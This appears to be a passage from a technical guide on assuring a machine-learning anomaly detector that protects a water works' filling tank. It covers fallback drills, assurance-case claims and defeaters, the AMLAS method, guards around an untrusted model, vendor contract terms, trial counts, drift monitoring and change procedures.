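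Fallback exercises have to include the people who would run the pumps. Zorz reports that leaders require IT security staff in 83% of their exercises but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. In Christopher's survey, organisations that included frontline technicians were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness, although better-prepared companies may be more likely to invite them.

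At the water works, the drill should take place on a day of low demand, with the tank 1.5 metres below overflowing. Filling at 10 millimetres a minute, the tank would overflow after two and a half hours. Engineers test the float switch that morning, and a technician stands at the motor starter with a radio. Anyone may stop the drill. The analyst and the operators know the date but not the times.

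| What the drill leader disables | What observers time | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The tap that feeds the detector, while its software keeps running | From the disconnection to the analyst's call to the control room | More than 10 minutes, or nobody notices |
| Power to the device that filters commands | The gap in traffic, and the arrival of a stop command sent straight afterwards | A gap of more than 1 second, or a lost command |
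| The control-room server and its screens | From the loss to an operator controlling the pump at the local panel | More than 20 minutes |
| The same equipment for the next 12 hours, including a shift change | Hand readings of level and chlorine, due every hour | A missed reading, or a value outside its permitted range |
| Nothing; the leader asks staff to restore everything | From the request to normal operation, with each check recorded | Anyone gives the tool back its authority before it passes the checks |

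The company can use the 12-hour drill to estimate, but not prove, whether it could run manually for 48 hours. The drill provides figures such as how many people each shift needed and how much chlorine and generator fuel they used.

The most experienced operator should watch the drill without helping. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. If the shift has to ask that operator how to start the pump by hand, the drill has failed, even if the pump starts within 20 minutes. After a failure in the second row of the table, the company should remove the filtering device from the command path until it passes a repeat test.

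## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid

By now the company has test results, drill records, wiring drawings and a set of rules, probably spread over a dozen files. An assurance case joins them into one argument that can be judged by somebody outside the project, such as the plant manager, an insurer or an inspector. It also records what each piece of evidence depends on, so staff know which tests to repeat when a sensor or a model changes.

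### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector cannot delay a message to the pump's PLC". The evidence might be a wiring drawing and a record of failed attempts to reach a spare PLC from the detector's side. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this case, the detector reads a copy of the traffic from a passive tap, and a one-way gateway blocks the return path.

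A defeater is a reason the claim might be false, such as a second network cable that is missing from the drawing. The company can answer a defeater with more evidence (here, by tracing every cable), narrow the claim, or record the defeater as a doubt that the approver knowingly accepts.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that every step in the argument be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are all true, the claim above them must be too. Suppose a supplier argues that its detector caught every test attack and will therefore catch attacks on the plant. This step is not deductive, because real attacks may differ from the test attacks. To repair it, the supplier has to add the claim that they do not differ and find evidence for it. Often there is no such evidence, and it is better to learn this before approval.

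The case also needs a top-level claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes claiming that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This wording is too general to test, so a company has to define each part of it for its own plant.

### A short case for an advisory detector

Suppose the water works wants a process detector to advise the security analyst about the filling tank. After the trials, the company took replayed readings off the tool's list and fitted a second level sensor on a different PLC. The top claim might read:

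*Version 4.2 of the detector, with the threshold fixed before the trial, gives the analyst timely advice about three attacks on the filling tank: a frozen level reading, a pump kept running after a stop command, and a set point raised in small steps. It does so in steady operation, filter cleaning, pump changeover and start-up, and adds no unacceptable risk to any essential function. This claim expires after 12 months, or earlier if a change undermines its evidence.*

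| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector cannot affect the process | Drawings, cable trace, failed attempts to reach a spare PLC | A contractor adds a cable later | Repeat the trace after any network work |
| 2. It detects more than 90% of each attack within 5 minutes | 29 trials of each attack in each mode, with no misses | The records contain only 12 start-ups | Claim a lower rate for start-up |
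| 3. It stays within the alarm budget | 30 days of shadow operation | The run took place in summer | Repeat it in January |
| 4. Staff can check the advice and stop the pump in time | Timed drill, using a camera and the gauge on the tank | At night the technician is 20 minutes away | Limit this claim to the day shift |
| 5. The tank stays safe if the detector misses an attack or stops | Float switch tests, fallback drill | Staff have dropped the weekly set-point review | Put the review back and check that it happens |
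| 6. Staff will notice when any of this stops being true | Monitoring records, with a named person for each measure | The named person leaves | The plant manager appoints a successor |

The first and fifth claims matter most. If both hold, an error in the second means the company misses a warning, but the electrical room does not flood. A reviewer with only one afternoon should therefore spend it checking the cables and the float switch.

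People tend to write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. One remedy is to have someone who had no part in choosing the tool read the case and argue for rejection. Any new defeater goes into the table, with either an answer or the approver's signature beside it.

### Claims to add before the tool may isolate a controller

If the company later wants the tool to isolate a PLC after a person approves, the tool will need a way to change a switch or firewall. The first claim will then no longer be true, so the company will need a new argument for everything that relied on the one-way gateway, not just extra claims at the end of the list.

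| New claim | Evidence | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can isolate only the listed PLCs, one at a time | Tests of its account and of the rate limit, with the model switched off | An attacker on the tool's computer can edit the list |
| Water level and chlorine stay within limits for two hours after an isolation | Bench tests and a trial on a day of low demand, with the pump both running and stopped | The chlorine controller keeps using the last flow value |
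| Somebody can still stop the pump in time | Timed test of the local stop button | Nobody is on site |
| An attacker cannot provoke a harmful isolation | Red-team tests from each position an attacker might hold | The testers never tried a forged address |
| Approvers refuse wrong proposals | Results of practice proposals | Approvers recognise the practice ones |
| Staff can reverse an isolation without the tool | Drill with the tool switched off | The bypass key is in another building |
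| The isolation usually prevents more harm than it causes | The cost comparison, with independent evidence for each alarm | The attacker has already changed the PLC's program |

Writing out the third claim shows that the rules suggested earlier for the tool conflict. They allow an approved isolation, which cuts off stop commands along with everything else, but forbid any action that blocks a stop command. The company has to resolve this before it grants the authority, either by installing a separately wired stop button in the control room or by allowing isolation only while a technician is at the site.

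### Assuring the learned component through its development

One way to support claims about a model is to examine how its developers built it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this at the University of York. It has six stages, shown here for the tank detector:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide what the plant needs from the learned component, for instance a warning within 5 minutes of a frozen level reading.
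2. **Requirements.** They turn that need into measurable performance and robustness. The score might have to cross the threshold within ten samples, even when a flow meter reads 2% high.
3. **Data.** They specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the records must be, and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers record why they chose this type of model and these settings, and test the result internally.
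5. **Verification.** Independent testers run the model on the verification data. A log describes how they kept those data away from the developers.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the model to the real system, test it in realistic scenarios and prepare for the errors they expect. They also monitor whether its assumptions still hold.

At each stage the team fills in a template for part of the argument, which takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

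AMLAS is an imperfect fit for anomaly detectors. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, but most detectors learn from normal operation and may never see a labelled attack. They also warn that developers often leave requirements implicit in the data, which is a particular problem for rare events. A year of plant records without an attack does not define what the detector should catch, so someone has to write that definition separately.

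AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the plant's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis did not include the stop command sent at two in the morning, an assurance case that followed AMLAS perfectly would not address it either.

### Guarding a component that nobody trusts

Conventional assurance of a critical component requires near-complete understanding of its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for machine learning. They therefore try to rely on the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some conventional enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

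Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this point more strongly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They treat the learned part as an untrusted black box that something else has to check while it runs, and argue that efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy usually provide little credible assurance. Both works are arguments from engineering principles and do not measure whether guarded systems have fewer accidents. But the principles have a long record in other safety-critical equipment, and they are easy to apply to actions at a plant. The firewall account limited to two prepared rules is an example of such a guard.

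Guards help much less with detection because, as the comparison with the Simplex architecture showed, no simple device can take over from a detector that misses an intruder. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that for some tasks the guard may itself have to use AI, but they want it to differ from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable. Installing two detectors from different vendors may make the guard different, but it doesn't show that the guard is more reliable.

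The two approaches overlap more than their differing emphases suggest. AMLAS allows a lighter burden on the model when non-ML equipment provides redundancy, and it requires the wider system to remain acceptably safe despite the model's predicted errors.

| | AMLAS | Guards around an untrusted component |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs from the vendor | Requirements, data records, development logs, independent test results | A full list of interfaces, permissions and failure behaviour |
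| What the buyer has to do | Judge the vendor's evidence and show that it fits the plant | Design, test and maintain the guards |
| Main difficulty with a closed product | The vendor may refuse access, or may not have kept the records | An undisclosed connection may bypass the guard |
| Better suited to | Claims about what the tool detects | Claims about what the tool cannot do |
| After a model update | Repeat at least the deployment stage | Check that the guards are unchanged and still work |

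A company that buys a closed product should base its safety claims on guards, because it can test those without the vendor's help. It can then use the AMLAS stages as a list of questions about detection. If the answers are poor, the tool may still be worth having for passive monitoring, but the plant must not depend on its warnings.

### What to require from the vendor

A vendor can write part of the case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its own case on those of its suppliers, and the assumptions in one case are linked to the claims in another. If the vendor's detection results rest on the assumption that every sensor sends a reading at least every 30 seconds, the water works has to show that its network delivers readings that often.

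*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) splits trust in a learned component into three claims: the required behaviour is the right one, the component behaves that way once deployed, and it will continue to do so. This is a practical way to divide the work between a plant and its security vendor. The plant has to establish the first claim itself, the vendor can contribute mainly to the second, and both have to support the third for as long as the tool is in use.

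The contract should require:

- the exact version of the software, model, threshold and settings, with a fingerprint for each file
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside the product, and details of where each model came from and where it runs
- the period, site and operating modes of the training data
- results for each attack, including the failures, with proof that the developers had not seen the test data
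- the conditions in which the vendor knows or expects the tool to fail
- written notice before any change, with security fixes delivered separately from changes to the model
- the right to postpone an update, and an installable copy of the previous version
- a ban on training with the plant's data without permission, and a statement of where those data are stored
- access for an independent assessor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary

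CISA supports several of these demands, including the bill of materials, explicit details of a product's AI features and a policy on how the vendor uses plant data. It also suggests obtaining proof that the vendor does regular security audits. In their plan for the NIST profile, Sheh and Stanley mention AI bills of materials as a way to make an assistant's recommendations traceable.

If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the company cannot compute a fingerprint of its file, and the vendor could replace the model without changing the product's name. In that case, the contract has to fix the model version, and the company should run a few known test cases every day to see whether the answers change.

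### How many trials are enough

The figure of 29 trials in the second claim comes from a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the tool misses an attack in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that *q* is below a limit, a tool exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

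With *q* at 10%, 28 trials give 0.052 and 29 give 0.047, so the company needs 29. With *q* at 1%, it needs 299.

| Miss probability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials if the tool misses none | Trials if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The specimen requirement is success in 9 out of 10 trials of each attack, but it does not specify the number of trials. If the company ran only ten and the tool passed nine, the true miss probability could be as high as 39% at the same confidence.

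A strict test also rejects many good tools. A tool that misses 5% of attacks has only a 23% chance of passing 29 trials without a miss. The company should therefore choose the number of trials and the permitted misses in advance. If it keeps testing until the tool passes by luck, the calculation no longer applies.

The trials also have to be independent. If an engineer replays the same recorded attack 299 times, a detector with no random element gives the same result every time, so the company learns no more than it would from one trial. Running 29 trials for each of three attacks in each of four modes takes 348 trials, and each must start from a different stretch of the records. A year of records contains only 12 start-ups, which allows 12 start-up trials of each attack. If the tool misses none of the 12, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 22% of such attacks during start-up.

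The trials have to represent the conditions in which the tool will operate. If the plant spends 4% of its time in start-up and the engineer picks 29 moments at random, there is a 31% chance that none of them falls in a start-up. The overall figure would still be correct as an average, but it would not reveal a tool that fails during every start-up. The assurance case therefore needs a separate count of trials for each operating mode.

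### An attacker does not pick at random

These figures are valid only if attacks on the plant occur in the same proportions as in the test. Equipment faults occur roughly at random, but an attacker looks for cases the tool misses.

Suppose an attack has 1,000 variants and the tool misses exactly one. The tool has a 74% chance of passing 299 random trials, and the company may then correctly state that it misses fewer than 1% of the variants. But an attacker who finds the missed variant can use it every time, so the miss probability for that attacker is 100%. More random trials would help very little unless one happened to use that variant.

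The figures remain useful for events that nobody has tailored to the tool, such as legitimate but unusual work that the isolating tool might mistake for an attack. If the tool proposes no isolation in 299 varied bench trials of such work, the company can claim a false-alarm rate below 1% for it. With 200 unusual jobs a year, that still allows up to 2 wrong proposals a year on average, which the approver has to catch. The figures also support a claim about a named attack if the attacker has not adapted its timing to the tool, and they help compare a new version with the old one.

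The case needs a different kind of evidence for an attacker who adapts. The limit on how far an undetected attacker can raise the water, taken from the work of Urbina and colleagues, does not depend on how often each attack occurs, provided that its assumptions about what the attacker controls hold. The protection provided by the float switch does not depend on attack frequency either. The case should also include red-team results, stated in plain terms such as "two testers with the manual and the threshold worked for ten days and found no way to provoke an isolation", and not converted into a percentage.

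### What makes evidence out of date

All the evidence describes a particular version of the tool in a particular plant, and both change.

| Change | Evidence it undermines | Least to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Detection and false-alarm results | Checks on the new training record, locked test set, shadow operation |
| Vendor update | Anything that depends on the changed part, including timing and network access | Fingerprints, connection checks, bench test, locked test set |
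| Replaced sensor | False-alarm results, and every trial that used the sensor | Comparison of old and new readings, new attack trials |
| New operating mode | The claim that the tests cover how the plant runs | Shadow operation and attack trials in that mode |
| Drift | False-alarm results, and possibly detection | Search for the cause, then the same steps as for retraining |
| New staff rota | Response times | Timed drill |

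Even a like-for-like sensor replacement can increase false alarms. In the earlier tank example, a threshold of 2 millimetres gave 1.2 false alarms a day when the prediction error had a standard deviation of 0.6 millimetres. If a new level sensor is slightly noisier and raises the standard deviation to 0.9 millimetres, the same threshold gives about 38 a day. The locked test set would not show this increase, because its readings come from the old sensor. The company has to add recordings from the new sensor before it relies on the set again.

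Copying a model from one site to another is also a change, and Blakely notes that the operator then has to retrain and requalify it. The fifty pumping stations may share one assurance case for the software, but each needs its own evidence on detection and false alarms.

CISA advises companies to keep refining their models with new plant data to reduce errors. Each new version needs its own evidence, so a plant with a small team might group changes and retrain twice a year, or sooner if monitoring shows drift.

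### A procedure for changes

1. **Describe the change.** An engineer lists what will be different and marks every claim in the case that depends on it. If nobody can say what an update changes, all the claims that depend on the software are in doubt.
2. **Save the running version.** This includes the model, threshold, settings and passwords needed to reinstall it without the vendor.
3. **Run the locked test set.** The old and new versions process the same data. The vendor learns how many attacks of each kind the new version missed, but does not see the recordings.
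4. **Test on the bench.** Any tool that can act has to pass the timing and stop-command tests again.
5. **Run both versions side by side.** The new one works in shadow operation for at least a week, and for 30 days after retraining. An analyst reviews every alarm that only one version raises.
6. **Roll out in stages.** With fifty stations, the company might start with one where a mistake does little harm, then add five, then the remaining 44, with a week between stages.
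7. **Keep a way back.** Staff rehearse the rollback before the first stage. They should be able to complete it within half an hour.
8. **Requalify.** The approver updates the case with the new version, the new evidence and a new expiry date, and only then restores any authority to act.

The locked set becomes less reliable as a test the more it is used. If a poor version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the vendor submits 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company should limit the number of attempts, for instance to two for each change, and keep some recordings unused until the final version is tested.

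If the vendor issued the update because attackers can exploit the old version, rolling back restores the vulnerability. In that case, staff should leave the tool off and use the fallback until a safe version is ready.

### Monitoring for drift

The company will usually notice drift that causes extra false alarms, because an analyst has to deal with them. Drift that makes the tool less sensitive is harder to notice, so the company also has to schedule more demanding periodic retests on a copy of the tool's data.

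| Measure | Threshold | Response | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False incidents in 30 days | More than 90 | Find the cause; stop any further rollout | Security analyst |
| Weekly median prediction error | 25% above its level at approval, two weeks running | Look for changed or worn equipment | Process engineer |
| Readings outside the range in the training data | More than 1% in a day | Warn the analyst that the results do not cover these conditions | Control engineer |
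| Ten altered-data attacks a month | Three or more missed | Reduce the tool to observing; run the full trials | Security analyst |
| Time from alarm to phone call | More than 8 minutes in a drill | Reduce the workload or change the rota | Duty manager |
| Fingerprints of software and model | Any unexplained difference | Treat the tool as compromised | OT administrator |
| Float switch test | More than a week late | Suspend the claim that the tank is safe without the tool | Maintenance manager |

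Most of these thresholds are judgements, and a company should adjust them after a few months of its own data. The threshold for the attack test is easier to justify. A tool that misses one attack in ten on average will miss three or more in a test of ten about 7% of the time, which means about one needless investigation every 14 months. A threshold of two would cause about three a year.

The third measure corresponds to an idea in Sheh and Stanley's plan, which describes systems that monitor for changes in the environment outside "verified regions of validity". For the water works, such a region might be the levels, flows and temperatures in the training and test records. A pump running faster than ever before may be healthy, but the company has no evidence about how the detector behaves at that speed.

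CISA recommends keeping timestamped logs of the tool's inputs and outputs, and holding regular reviews with vendors and operators. A quarterly meeting is a good time to review the table and the assurance case together. If the people responsible have nothing to report for a year, someone should check that they are still taking measurements.

### Urgent security updates

A security team may want to install a fix the same day, because attackers can quickly start using a newly published weakness. Safety approval can take weeks, which leaves the weakness open for longer, but a hurried update can itself cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did.

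When an update fixes a security weakness, running a short set of prepared tests before installing it will often be better than installing it at once or waiting for a 30-day approval. Suppose the chance that somebody exploits the weakness is 0.1% a day, and the update has a 2% chance of causing an outage if nobody tests it, 0.2% after one day of tests and almost none after the 30-day approval. If an attack and an outage are equally harmful, installing at once carries a risk of about 2%, waiting 30 days about 3%, and testing for a day about 0.3%. These figures are invented, and they would change if attackers were already using the weakness.

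The company should agree on this fast route in advance. For the water works, the one-day tests might cover starting and stopping the tool, message timing, every stop command and the locked test set. Two named people may then approve the update for one station. Until the full procedure is complete, the tool may give advice but not act. If even a day is too long, staff can disconnect the tool's management link or switch commands to the hardware bypass while they test.

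How often this conflict arises depends on how the tool is installed. If a passive detector sits behind a one-way gateway, a bad update can stop its alerts but cannot affect the pump, so the security team can update it within a day without reopening the safety claims. If the tool sits in the command path, every update reopens those claims. Railways keep a separate cybersecurity case for the same purpose, so that security updates don't reopen the safety claims. This separation works only while updates leave the guards unchanged. If a vendor ships the model and the list of permitted actions in the same file, the separation is lost, and the company should put every such update through the full procedure.
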